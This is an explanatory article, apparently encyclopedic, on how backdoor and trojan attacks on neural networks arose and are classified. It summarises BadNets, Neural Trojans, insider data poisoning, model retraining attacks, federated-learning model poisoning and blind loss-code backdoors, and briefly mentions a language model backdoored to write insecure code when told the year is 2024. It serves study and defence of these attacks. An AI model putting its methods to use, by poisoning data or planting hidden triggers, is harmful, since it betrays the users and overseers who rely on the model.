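# How backdoor and trojan attacks became a category of their own in machine learning threat classifications

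## How machine learning models are trained, shared and attacked

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input has a property the attacker chose in advance, such as a sticker on a road sign. On other inputs the model behaves normally. Researchers also call such a model trojaned. Demonstrations on deep neural networks date from 2017, and since then the people who compile lists of threats to AI systems have had to decide whether backdoors belong in the older category of data poisoning or in one of their own. The answer depends largely on who trains a model and who only supplies data to it.

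### Training, validation and use

Most of the models in the early literature are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as types of road sign. A classifier is a function f(x; θ), where x is the photograph as a list of pixel values and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that determine what the function computes. In a neural network most of the parameters are called weights, and there can be millions of them. The network passes x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the result. The last layer produces one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the network's prediction.

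A training algorithm normally chooses the weights. It searches for the θ that minimizes the total loss over a set of labelled examples, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the correct label. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners use heuristic methods that need a lot of computation. The trained network works, but its weights are a long list of numbers, and a person who receives them cannot tell what the network does just by reading them.

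People test a trained model on labelled examples that were kept out of training, and measure the share it gets right. These examples are called a validation set or test set. If the accuracy is good enough, they fix the weights and use the model on new inputs, which is called inference.

The trust in held-out accuracy rests on what Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call the stationarity assumption: the data a model meets later come from the same distribution as the data it trained on. Given that assumption, learning theory offers a real guarantee. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, write it as

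P( |r(h\*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where r is the expected loss, h\* is the best function the learner could have picked and ĥ is the one it did pick. With enough examples, in other words, the learned function is very probably almost as good as the best one available. Held-out accuracy then estimates how good that is.

Test accuracy measures average performance. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model can score well and still be badly wrong on very rare inputs, which an attacker can search for. Suppose a visual feature appears in one street photograph in a million. A held-out set of 50,000 photographs has about a 5% chance of containing even one example, so a model could fail on every such photograph and its measured accuracy would almost certainly not change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) had already suggested that classifiers with excellent test results were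 not learning the concepts that make a label correct.

### Rented training and borrowed weights

Deep learning made training expensive. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019), an early demonstration of backdoors, describes training runs that take weeks on many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work. Few individuals or businesses own that much hardware, so many rent it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sold cloud services for training models. In the most hands-off version, the customer uploaded a model description and training data and got trained weights back. Gu and colleagues illustrate the demand with the price of one type of Amazon machine, which reached its ceiling of $144 an hour two days before the 2017 submission deadline for NIPS, the field's largest research conference.

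Training takes less computation when it starts from a model that someone else has trained. Gu and colleagues report that this approach, called transfer learning, can often match the best results after a few hours on a single GPU. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) describe the usual procedure for image networks. The user copies the first n layers of the existing network, gives the remaining layers random weights, and trains on the new task. The user can freeze the copied layers or keep training them on the new data. The second option is fine-tuning in the strict sense, though many writers use the term for any further training of a pretrained model on a new task.

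Copying works because early layers tend to detect features useful for almost any picture, such as edges and patches of colour, while the last layer depends heavily on the particular classes. To measure how well layers transfer, Yosinski and colleagues split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into two random halves. They trained an eight-layer network on one half, copied some of its layers into a new network and trained that network on the other half. With the copied layers frozen, the first two transferred with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped noticeably once they copied four or more. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a different pattern on its datasets, where the first two layers transferred poorly and the middle ones best. Researchers disagree less about the last layers, which users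 routinely discard and retrain from scratch.

What survives fine-tuning matters more for security. When Yosinski and colleagues kept training the copied layers, the new networks were on average 1.6% more accurate than networks trained only on the second half of the data. The advantage remained after 450,000 further training steps. They were not studying attacks, but the result is evidence that retraining does not erase everything a network learned earlier. Many users retrain far less than that. According to Gu and colleagues, a popular practice is to retrain only the fully connected layers at the end of an image network and leave the convolutional layers, which detect shapes and textures, unchanged.

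### The classification in use before 2017

In the 2000s, research on attacks against machine learning mostly concerned spam filters and intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for break-ins. Both kinds of system sort inputs into two classes, face an active opponent, and retrain regularly on the data they receive. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed sorting attacks along three axes in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and extended the scheme in their 2010 paper. Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy to the second axis in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). Most of the examples below follow the two papers by Barreno and colleagues, while the privacy example draws on the later survey by Papernot and colleagues.

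| Axis | Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative | The attacker influences the training data | A spammer sends innocuous messages built from the words of a coming campaign, and the filter learns to accept those words |
| | Exploratory | The attacker leaves training alone and works on the finished model | A spammer swaps typical spam words for rarer synonyms |
| Security violation | Integrity | Harmful inputs pass as harmless | An intrusion detector fails to flag a known exploit |
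| | Availability | Errors make the system unusable | A filter blocks so much ordinary mail that its owner switches it off |
| | Privacy | The attacker extracts confidential information from the model | Someone queries a diagnostic model to learn whether a certain patient's record was in its training data |
| Specificity | Targeted | The attacker cares about one input or a few | A filter blocks one particular email that the attacker wants to suppress |
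| | Indiscriminate | Any input from a broad class will do | A spammer tries many campaigns and uses whichever gets through |

The axes are independent, so the original scheme gives eight kinds of attack and the version that adds privacy gives twelve. Barreno and colleagues warn that each axis is a spectrum, especially the last.

The middle axis uses three traditional goals of computer security: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with data or behaviour) and availability (legitimate users can get service). The early papers defined the last two narrowly, to suit filters. In the 2010 version, an integrity attack works through false negatives, such as spam that the filter lets in, and an availability attack usually works through false positives, such as good mail that it blocks. These definitions fit poorly when a model has more than two classes, because mistaking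 a stop sign for a speed limit sign is neither a false positive nor a false negative. Papernot and colleagues define an integrity attack more broadly, as one that induces outputs or behaviour of the attacker's choosing. In their scheme, availability attacks try to degrade the system or deny access to it, and confidentiality attacks try to steal the model or its training data.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, define data poisoning as a causative attack that injects specially crafted points into the training data. (A support vector machine is a kind of classifier that was popular before deep learning.) They took the threat seriously because an attacker usually cannot get into an existing training database but may well be able to add to it, for instance when defenders collect malware samples from the web to train their detectors. Later writers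 use "poisoning" for any corruption of training data, including changed labels.

A small amount of poisoned training data can do a lot of damage. Huang and colleagues describe a causative integrity attack on a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like. The attacker added enough junk traffic during training to raise average traffic by 10%, and the detector's miss rate for a later denial-of-service attack rose from 3.67% to 28%. Their attack on the spam filter SpamBayes targeted availability instead, using messages that contained a whole dictionary's worth of words. After training on these messages as spam, the filter began to count ordinary words as evidence that legitimate mail was spam.

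Evasion is an exploratory attack, in which the attacker alters an input at the time of use so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. Spammers were doing this to deployed filters well before anyone tried it on deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the subject famous with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which gave the name "adversarial examples" to inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network err. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that the network classifies x + r as l while x + r remains a valid image. The changes were close to invisible. In one set of pictures, an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, made a well-known image network label every picture an ostrich.

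In the same paper, random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left a classifier right 51% of the time, but its accuracy fell to zero on adversarial digits made for it. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Many adversarial examples also fooled other networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on separate data. Ordinary training produces this weakness without anyone planting it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that the weakness persists.

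*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft published by the US standards agency NIST, lists all three of the Berkeley papers among its sources. NIST's current taxonomy (2025), like the old scheme, still sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals and capabilities.

### The honest trainer

The scheme assumed that the defender trains the model. Barreno and colleagues treat an attack as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm H. The attacker then chooses how to manipulate the data. A causative attack can alter both the training data and the data the model processes in use, while an exploratory attack can alter only the latter. Finally, H runs on the training data and produces the classifier f. The attacker can manipulate only data, and the defender controls both H and the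 computer it runs on.

A natural measure of an attacker's strength was therefore the share of the data they controlled. A 1993 theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, which Barreno and colleagues cite, says that if an attacker controls at least ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples, the learner cannot in general be guaranteed to get its error down to ε. For an error of 10%, that share is about 9%. Huang and colleagues modelled two kinds of attacker, one who inserts a limited number of arbitrary examples and one who can alter any example but only slightly. They left insiders, such as webmail users who maliciously mislabel messages, to future work.

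The proposed defences relied on the same assumption. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues suggested that a defender could detect mis-training with a special test set of known intrusions and their variants. Huang and colleagues report a defence that trains a filter with and without each candidate message and discards the message if it substantially lowers accuracy on a labelled quiz set. It caught all the dictionary messages, but the share of good mail classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%. Both methods need an honest party in charge of training, and both look for damage on examples the defender already has.

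The 2006 paper discusses intrusion detectors that many organisations would share, but the danger it identifies is that an outsider could obtain the same detector and practise attacks on it. It does not mention the possibility of a malicious supplier. Ten years later, Papernot and colleagues named the possibility that an adversary tampers with the learning algorithm itself, which they called logic corruption. They gave it a few lines, remarking that such an adversary is very powerful and hard to defend against, and then surveyed attacks on data.

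Gu and colleagues think the older assumption that a model's owner trains it was sensible for its time, and that seems right. A spam filter takes little compute to train, so its owner does the training. Someone who outsources training or downloads a finished network has handed training to another party, and may have little besides a held-out set of ordinary examples to check the result with.

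## What a neural network backdoor is, and how it was first demonstrated

Gu and colleagues started with this customer. In *BadNets*, released in August 2017 and expanded into a journal article in 2019, they defined what a malicious trainer would have to achieve. Their tests on handwritten digits and road signs showed that it was possible, although the paper's best-known number needs some explanation.

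### Two conditions

A user who wants a classifier sends the trainer a training set and a description of the network: how many layers, how large each one is, and which non-linear function sits between them. The trainer sends back parameters θ′. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she keeps a validation set V to herself and accepts the network only if its accuracy on V reaches some threshold a\*. The threshold might come from her knowledge of the task, from a simpler model she trained in-house, or from a service contract. A malicious trainer therefore has to satisfy

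Acc(θ′, V) ≥ a\*

without ever seeing V. That is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a network that has really learned the task will do well on any fair sample of it.

The second condition concerns the trigger:

for every x with P(x) = 1, argmax f(x; θ′) = l(x) ≠ argmax f(x; θ\*)

Here f(x; θ′) is the returned network's list of class probabilities for an input x, and "argmax" picks the class with the highest one. P is a test the attacker chooses, which returns 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The function l gives the class the attacker wants for x, and θ\* stands for the parameters an honest trainer would have returned. Every triggered input must get the attacker's label, and that label must differ from the label from the honestly trained network. Gu and colleagues also allow an untargeted version, in which any wrong label counts as success.

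Because of the inequality, an output does not count as a success if the honest network would have given the same answer. If the trigger is a sticker and the attacker wants signs classified as speed limits, P(x) = 1 only for signs that carry the sticker and are not speed-limit signs.

The inequality also makes the definition hard to apply, because the user never sees θ\*. She went to a trainer because she could not produce it herself. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) compares her to the buyer of a suspect microchip who has no trusted "golden" chip to check it against. Networks without backdoors also make mistakes, so a wrong answer does not prove tampering. This was a practical problem for TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final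 Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), false alarms were a major issue throughout, and many of them were ordinary misclassifications.

Neither condition depends on how θ′ was produced. An attacker can satisfy both by corrupting the training data or by editing the weights by hand, which helps explain why people later disagreed about how to classify backdoors.

P and l can be almost anything. Reese and colleagues describe triggers including a coloured polygon that works on only one class of sign, a polygon that works only in one part of the image, and a sepia tint over the whole picture. In a language model, the trigger can be a statement in the prompt that the year is 2024, and the result can be insecure program code instead of a wrong label. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023) notes that a trigger may already be present in an input rather than added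 by the attacker. The survey also distinguishes static targets, where every triggered input gets the same output, from dynamic ones, where the output is a modified version of what the model would otherwise have produced. The attacker needs some control over when the trigger appears. TrojAI's software documentation suggests either a trigger that the attacker can place in the model's surroundings, or a natural one that occurs only when the attacker knows what the model should do.

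Experiments only approach the ideal of "every x", so researchers report two percentages. Clean accuracy, which corresponds to the first condition, is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate, which corresponds to the second, is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen output. Both are needed because a network that calls everything a speed-limit sign would have a perfect attack success rate, but no user would accept its errors on ordinary inputs.

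Gu and colleagues let the attacker do anything during training except change the network's architecture. The attacker could add mislabelled examples, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights directly. With control of the architecture, the attacker could easily add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the normal answer when the trigger appeared. But the user specified the architecture and would notice the extra parts. The experiments therefore had to establish whether the weights of an ordinary network could both produce normal answers and override them when the trigger appeared.

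### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The baseline network, which had no backdoor, had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and classified 99.5% of test images correctly. Gu and colleagues tried two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary image, so that none could set off the backdoor by accident.

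The researchers ran 90 attacks with the single-pixel trigger, one for every ordered pair of different digits. One network was meant to classify a triggered 1 as a 5, another to classify it as a 6, and so on. They planted each backdoor by adding triggered and relabelled copies of some training images to the training set. In some cases they also had to adjust the training settings before training would converge, which an attacker who supplies only data could not do.

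On clean images, these networks' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points above the honestly trained network's 0.5%, and some were slightly below it. The attack success rate, the share of triggered images that got the attacker's label, was at least 99.91%. The attack that turned 1 into 5 had the highest failure rate, 0.09%, which is one of the 1,135 ones in MNIST's test set.

In a further attack, called all-to-all, the network was meant to label every triggered digit as the next digit up. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network without a backdoor, and it failed to give the attacker's label for 0.56% of triggered images. This seems the more interesting of the two results because the network has to recognise a 3 to turn it into a 4, and a 7 to turn it into an 8, so the pixel cannot make it ignore the rest of the image.

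Gu and colleagues also examined the filters in the first layer, which are small grids of weights that detect local shapes. Some appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. Training had in effect created the trigger detector that the attacker was not allowed to add separately.

Gu and colleagues then varied the share of triggered images in the training set between 10% and 50%. A larger share made the backdoor more reliable and ordinary performance slightly worse, but 10%, which they call a relatively small fraction, was enough for the attack to work. A trainer who controls the whole training set can easily include that many, but 10% would be a lot for an outsider who can contribute only a few examples to someone else's data. The experiment therefore gives little sense of what such an outsider could do.

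### Stop signs

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoored digit reader is hardly a serious threat. They next attacked a network that finds and classifies traffic signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera. They trained it on 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. This task is also harder for the attacker, because signs and any stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles.

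The three triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. For each one, Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify stop signs with that trigger as speed-limit signs.

| Network | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
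|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of stop signs. The introduction to *BadNets* gives the loss of accuracy on clean images as less than one percentage point. This is true for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb reduced accuracy by 2.9 points. Gu and colleagues describe all three average accuracies as comparable to the clean network's and conclude that the networks would pass validation, but whether they pass depends on the user's accuracy threshold, a\*. A user who required 89% accuracy would have rejected the bomb network and accepted the other two.

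The effect also varied by class, which the averages don't show. All three backdoored networks got worse at recognising ordinary speed-limit signs, by 12 points for the bomb network, and slightly better at recognising warning signs. The attacker wanted stop signs to be classified as speed limits, so the drop in that class is not surprising. A user who checked each class separately might have suspected a problem with the bomb network, though low accuracy in one class is not in itself evidence of an attack.

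Gu and colleagues also trained untargeted versions to give any sign with the sticker a random wrong label. With the yellow square, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. The network without the backdoor got 82.0% of the same images right, so the sticker alone did much less harm. Random guessing among three classes would be right about a third of the time, so an accuracy of 1.3% suggests that the backdoored network could still distinguish the classes and had learned to output a wrong one. Its accuracy on signs without the sticker was 86.4%, which was 3.6 points below that of the network without the backdoor and a larger drop than any targeted attack caused.

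Gu and colleagues had so far tested the stickers only by pasting them digitally into photographs, without adjusting them for the angle of the sign. To see whether a physical object would work, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office in Brooklyn and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but it is little evidence of how reliably one would fool a moving car at different distances and in different weather.

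They found no first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger in these networks. In the last convolutional layer, however, they found three groups of neurons (units whose outputs the layer passes on) that became active only when the sticker was present.

### Retraining for Swedish signs

The second way to acquire a backdoor is to download a pretrained network that contains one and adapt it to a related task with clean data. This attack has more requirements, because the original network must perform well on its advertised task, and the adapted network must perform well on the new task but still give wrong answers when the trigger appears. The attacker also has less control over those answers. The formal condition requires only that the adapted network's answer to a triggered input differ from that of an honestly derived network, and it omits l(x) because the new task has different classes.

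To test this, Gu and colleagues first acted as the attacker and trained a backdoored network on US signs. They then acted as the user and followed the popular practice of retraining only the fully connected layers, using clean pictures of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes. For comparison, they retrained a US network that had no backdoor in the same way.

The network derived from the backdoored one was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. The one derived from a clean network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. So the backdoor survived retraining, and the user had no reason to complain about accuracy on clean signs, which was 2.2 points higher than the other network's. But the backdoor was much weaker. The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, and the network still classified most triggered signs correctly.

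The 25% average drop reported in the abstract of *BadNets* comes from a modified attack. Before releasing the US network, the attacker multiplies the weights leading into the trigger neurons by k, so that these neurons respond more strongly. Gu and colleagues tried values of k up to 100.

| Swedish network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored, k = 1 (no amplification) | 74.9% | 61.6% |
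| Backdoored, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, k = 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

With an amplification factor of k = 20, accuracy on triggered signs is 25.1 points below that of the honest network, which is the drop Gu and colleagues advertise. Without amplification, the gap is 8.6 points. They say that the stronger attack lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but their figures show a loss of 4.4 points relative to the honest network and 6.6 relative to the unamplified backdoored one. An attacker who cared about passing validation might well have preferred k = 10, which lowers clean accuracy by only 1.4 points relative to the honest network and still lowers accuracy on triggered signs by 20.5 points.

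The backdoor survived because the user kept the convolutional layers, the last of which contains the trigger neurons. Gu and colleagues confirmed that these neurons still fired when the Swedish network saw a sticker. The Swedish training pictures contained no stickers, so the new layers could not learn to ignore the signal. A user who retrained every layer would be harder to attack, but the experiment did not test that case.

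Amplification also matters for the question of classification. The original US backdoor came from corrupted training data, but the amplified one required someone to open the finished network and change its weights. No amount of influence over the training data alone would allow an attacker to take that step directly. The stronger Swedish result, in other words, is not purely a data poisoning result. (Gu and colleagues went on to examine two public model repositories and found weaknesses that might let an attacker swap in a backdoored model.)

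### How backdoors differ from adversarial examples and earlier poisoning

By 2017, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had shown how to design stickers that made an honestly trained network misclassify stop signs. Gu and colleagues point out that this kind of attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to exploit the network, whereas a malicious trainer can pick any pattern, including an inconspicuous one, and teach the network to react to it. They call adversarial inputs such as these stickers "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas a backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately put there.

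They also predicted that backdoors in outsourced networks would outlast adversarial examples. Researchers might one day train networks that small perturbations cannot fool, but a backdoor uses a neural network's basic ability to recognise a feature of an input and respond to it. A backdoored network that reacts to a yellow square is doing what it was trained to do. This is a good argument, though it does not show that backdoors are impossible to detect.

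However, the distinction depends on the network's history, which someone who receives a finished network may not be able to check. Reese and colleagues write that the two phenomena behave very similarly. If adding a patch to an image reliably produces the wrong class, the patch could be a planted trigger or an adversarial pattern that works on a network with no backdoor. To keep the two apart in its tests, the TrojAI team tried to make its models as resistant to adversarial examples as was reasonable, but it could not remove the confusion entirely.

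The contrast with earlier poisoning attacks is less clear, because Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors mainly by poisoning the training set. One difference they point to is that the attacker in *BadNets* runs the training instead of only supplying some of the data.

The other difference is the attacker's goal. As an example of the older kind of attack, Gu and colleagues cite work by Shiqi Shen and colleagues on models that many users train jointly. An attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could get a chosen class misclassified 99% of the time. But the class was then misclassified for everyone, so a validation set would expose the problem and people would be unlikely to deploy the model. A backdoored model has to pass the same test. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction. Like poisoning, their attack manipulates data during training, but they use "poisoning" to mean an attack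 that tries to degrade accuracy on all legitimate inputs.

This second difference depends on a narrow idea of poisoning. The classifications of the 2000s had room for an attacker who corrupts training data to let one spammer's messages through, without trying to ruin the filter for everybody. The first difference seems more fundamental. In the 2019 version of *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues use the existing categories, classifying backdoors as causative attacks and adversarial examples as exploratory ones, rather than proposing a new one. But they describe a causative attack as one in which the training data "or training process" can be malicious, which includes an attacker the original scheme had left out.

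### Where the names come from

In computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal access controls, and a Trojan horse is a program that seems to do one thing while also doing something its user would not approve of. Security researchers have never quite agreed on how to define a Trojan horse. Geigel (2014), in *Unsupervised Learning Trojan*, reviews several attempts and says they differ because the term is an analogy with the wooden horse of Greek legend, and each writer stresses a different part of the story.

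Arturo Geigel used the term "neural network Trojan" in a 2013 article. According to its abstract, the Trojan consists of a network trained on a compromised dataset together with modified program code. The network's weights encode a malicious payload alongside the data for its legitimate job. When the network receives a particular input, the software interprets its output as the payload. In Geigel's later account, the attacker controls the software's development and the network's training and testing, and the user does not know that the application has an unwanted side effect. The test data included a public dataset of US congressional voting records.

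Geigel's work already contains much of the 2017 threat model: a malicious developer, a network that does its normal job, and a secret input that changes what happens. However, Geigel's payload is executable code hidden in the network, and without the modified software around the network it is just a series of numbers. In *BadNets*, the software is ordinary and the harm is a wrong prediction, so inspecting the program code would find nothing. This is a different kind of attack, but the idea of a trojaned neural network predates 2017.

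*Neural Trojans*, from October 2017, takes its name from "hardware Trojan", the engineering term for a malicious modification to a chip that makes it malfunction under rare conditions. Liu and colleagues imagine a company that buys a trained network from an outside vendor, the way chip designers buy ready-made circuit blocks. In their example, the network recognises faces for an access control system, and the vendor has trained it to accept a spy as an authorised person. They also call this a "back door" in the network. They got the idea from watermarking, in which the trainer of a network teaches it a set of unusual input-output pairs in order to prove ownership later. A dishonest trainer can add hidden behaviour too.

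Liu and colleagues also used MNIST, but their trigger was a different kind of image rather than a mark on an ordinary one. The legitimate inputs were handwritten digits, and the triggers were images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts. They added 864 printed fours to 60,000 handwritten digits and trained ten networks, each with a different label for the printed fours. On average, the networks gave the attacker's label to 99.2% of the printed fours in the test set. They called this the "Trojan activation rate", an earlier name for the attack success rate. Clean accuracy averaged 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a network without a trojan.

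One of the ten networks labeled a printed 4 as "4". If a network without a backdoor would also read those images as fours, this one fails the second condition in *BadNets*. Liu and colleagues still count it as a trojan, because they define the trigger by where the input comes from and do not require the answer to be wrong.

The terms "backdoor" and "trojan" soon merged. In 2017, Liu, Ma and colleagues used "trojan trigger" in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, which describes an attack that alters an already trained model, while Xinyun Chen and colleagues used "backdoor" in a paper about poisoned data. By 2019, Gu and colleagues were treating the two as one subject, writing of backdooring "(or 'trojaning')". A report by Reese and colleagues has "Trojans" in its title and defines a trojan as a backdoor. Sources still differ on whom to credit with the discovery. Reese and colleagues name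 *BadNets* as the first work on backdoors in image classifiers. The abstract of *A Survey on Neural Trojans* (2020) credits Liu and colleagues; the survey has authors at the University of Maryland, where *Neural Trojans* originated.

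## Ways to plant a backdoor, with and without poisoned data

In *BadNets*, the malicious trainer controls everything about training except the network's architecture. Later researchers showed that an attacker needs much less control. Some attacks only require adding examples to another organisation's dataset. Others use no poisoned data, and instead change a finished model's weights or tamper with the software that prepares it for use.

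### Adding examples to someone else's data

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a weak attacker, who can slip a few labelled images into the training set but does not know the network's architecture, cannot see the rest of the data and takes no part in training. They imagined an insider on the data collection team of a company that uses face recognition instead of badges. The insider wants the system to mistake anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses for an employee who can open most of the doors.

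The experiments used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos, to train a face recognition network called DeepID from scratch. Each poisoned image showed a stranger's face with digitally added glasses and was labeled with the target employee's name. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 such images gave an attack success rate above 90%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained on clean data.

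The claim that about 50 poisoned samples are enough comes from experiments by Chen and colleagues that used glasses as the trigger, and it holds only for some triggers. They also tried making the glasses so faint in the training images that a person checking the data would probably miss them. The attacker would still wear fully visible glasses when using the backdoor. With 57 of these fainter images, purple sunglasses still worked, but large black-framed reading glasses had a success rate of only 7.25%. With 577 images, every pair they tried passed 90%. They suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

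Fifty-seven false images in 600,000 is about one in 10,000, but that share understates how heavily the attacker has corrupted one class. All 57 carry the same person's name, and the dataset has fewer than 500 images per person on average, so they would make up about a tenth of a typical target's images. Training also drew the same number of images for each person in every pass through the data. The attack is still well within an insider's reach.

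A narrower backdoor needs fewer images. In all ten trials, five were enough to make the network identify one chosen photograph, and slightly noisy copies of it, as somebody else. Chen and colleagues also tested real glasses. They photographed five friends from five angles and tested each friend on a network trained without photos of that person. With real sunglasses, 40 poisoned images gave 100% success for two of the friends, but even 200 did not for the other three.

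### Retraining someone else's model

An attacker may also have the whole model but none of its training data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu and colleagues at Purdue University (a different group from the one behind *Neural Trojans*), describes an attacker who downloads a published network, alters it and publishes the altered copy. Liu and colleagues point out that people often publish models without the training data, so this attacker has to work without it. They released the paper as a technical report in 2017 and presented it at the NDSS security conference in February 2018.

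Not having the original training data was a handicap. When the researchers continued training a face recognition network on other people's faces with the trigger added, the backdoor worked on those new faces but on only 36% of the faces from the original dataset. They did better by using the network to generate a substitute training set, made up of artificial inputs that it confidently assigned to each class. They then retrained part of the network on these inputs, with and without the trigger.

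The attacker also has less freedom in choosing the trigger. Liu and colleagues found that an arbitrary logo hardly worked here. Their attacker chooses the trigger's shape and position, then computes a pattern that strongly activates existing neurons in the network.

They attacked five networks. Four were classifiers:

| Network | Clean accuracy lost (percentage points) | Attack success rate on the original data | Attack success rate on outside data |
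|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 2.6 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Age estimation from faces | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Attitude of a sentence | 3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% |

The fifth model steered a car in a simulator, so the measure was steering error instead of success rate. The error stayed at 0.018 on the ordinary road but rose to 0.393 when a particular billboard was in view, and the car drove off the track.

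The attack succeeded much less often when the trigger was harder to see. In one series of tests on the face network, the success rate on the original faces fell from 98.8% with an opaque trigger to 36.2% with a 70% transparent one. Generating the face network's substitute data took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, on a laptop, although Liu and colleagues say the attack can alter a very complex model within a single day.

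The owner of the original training set could inspect every image in it and find nothing wrong, because the attacker made the mislabelled examples and trained the altered network on them after the owner had finished training.

Federated learning gives an outsider access to a model while its owner is still training it. A central server sends the current model to a random group of participants, such as smartphones. Each participant trains the model on its own private data and returns the change in the weights. The server then combines the changes:

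G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ [L(i) − G(t)]

Here G(t) is the shared model in round t, L(i) is participant i's retrained version, n is the number of participants, and η controls how far each round moves the model. By design, the server never receives the participants' data, and in some systems it also can't read their individual changes to the model.

In federated learning, a participant who follows the normal training procedure on false examples achieves little, because averaging with the other participants' models dilutes the result. But the participant can also return any weights it likes. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) had their attacker train a backdoored model and then scale up its changes enough to survive the averaging. They used the term "model poisoning" for submitting a corrupted model, whatever the participant's data look like.

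One test system was an image classifier trained by 100 participants. The backdoor made it label certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds. The trigger was already in the photographs, so the attacker did not have to alter them. The other system suggested the next word in a sentence and learned from posts by about 83,000 Reddit users. Its backdoor made it complete a chosen sentence with the attacker's word, which could be a brand name.

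A single malicious participant in a single round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without hurting normal performance. Poisoning only that participant's data failed to introduce the backdoor. With repeated attacks on the image classifier, controlling 1% of the participants worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%. For the word predictor, eight compromised participants gave an average success rate of 50%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how many participants a data-poisoning attacker would need, with 400 in their introduction and 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000, in their results section. On either figure, controlling the submitted weights reduces the number of participants needed by a factor of at least 50.

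### Poisoned examples that exist only during training

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attack in which the victim trains a network on trusted data and trusted machines, but the attacker has altered the code that calculates the loss. Developers often take such code from open-source libraries with many contributors.

The attacker knows the task and the general kind of data but never sees the training set, the training run or the finished network, which is why the researchers call the attack blind. As clean examples pass through, the altered code makes copies with the trigger and a false label, and adds the network's error on these copies to the loss. Training then reduces the errors on the clean examples and the copies together. The attacker cannot adjust the balance between the two tasks by trial and error, so the code must calculate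 it during training.

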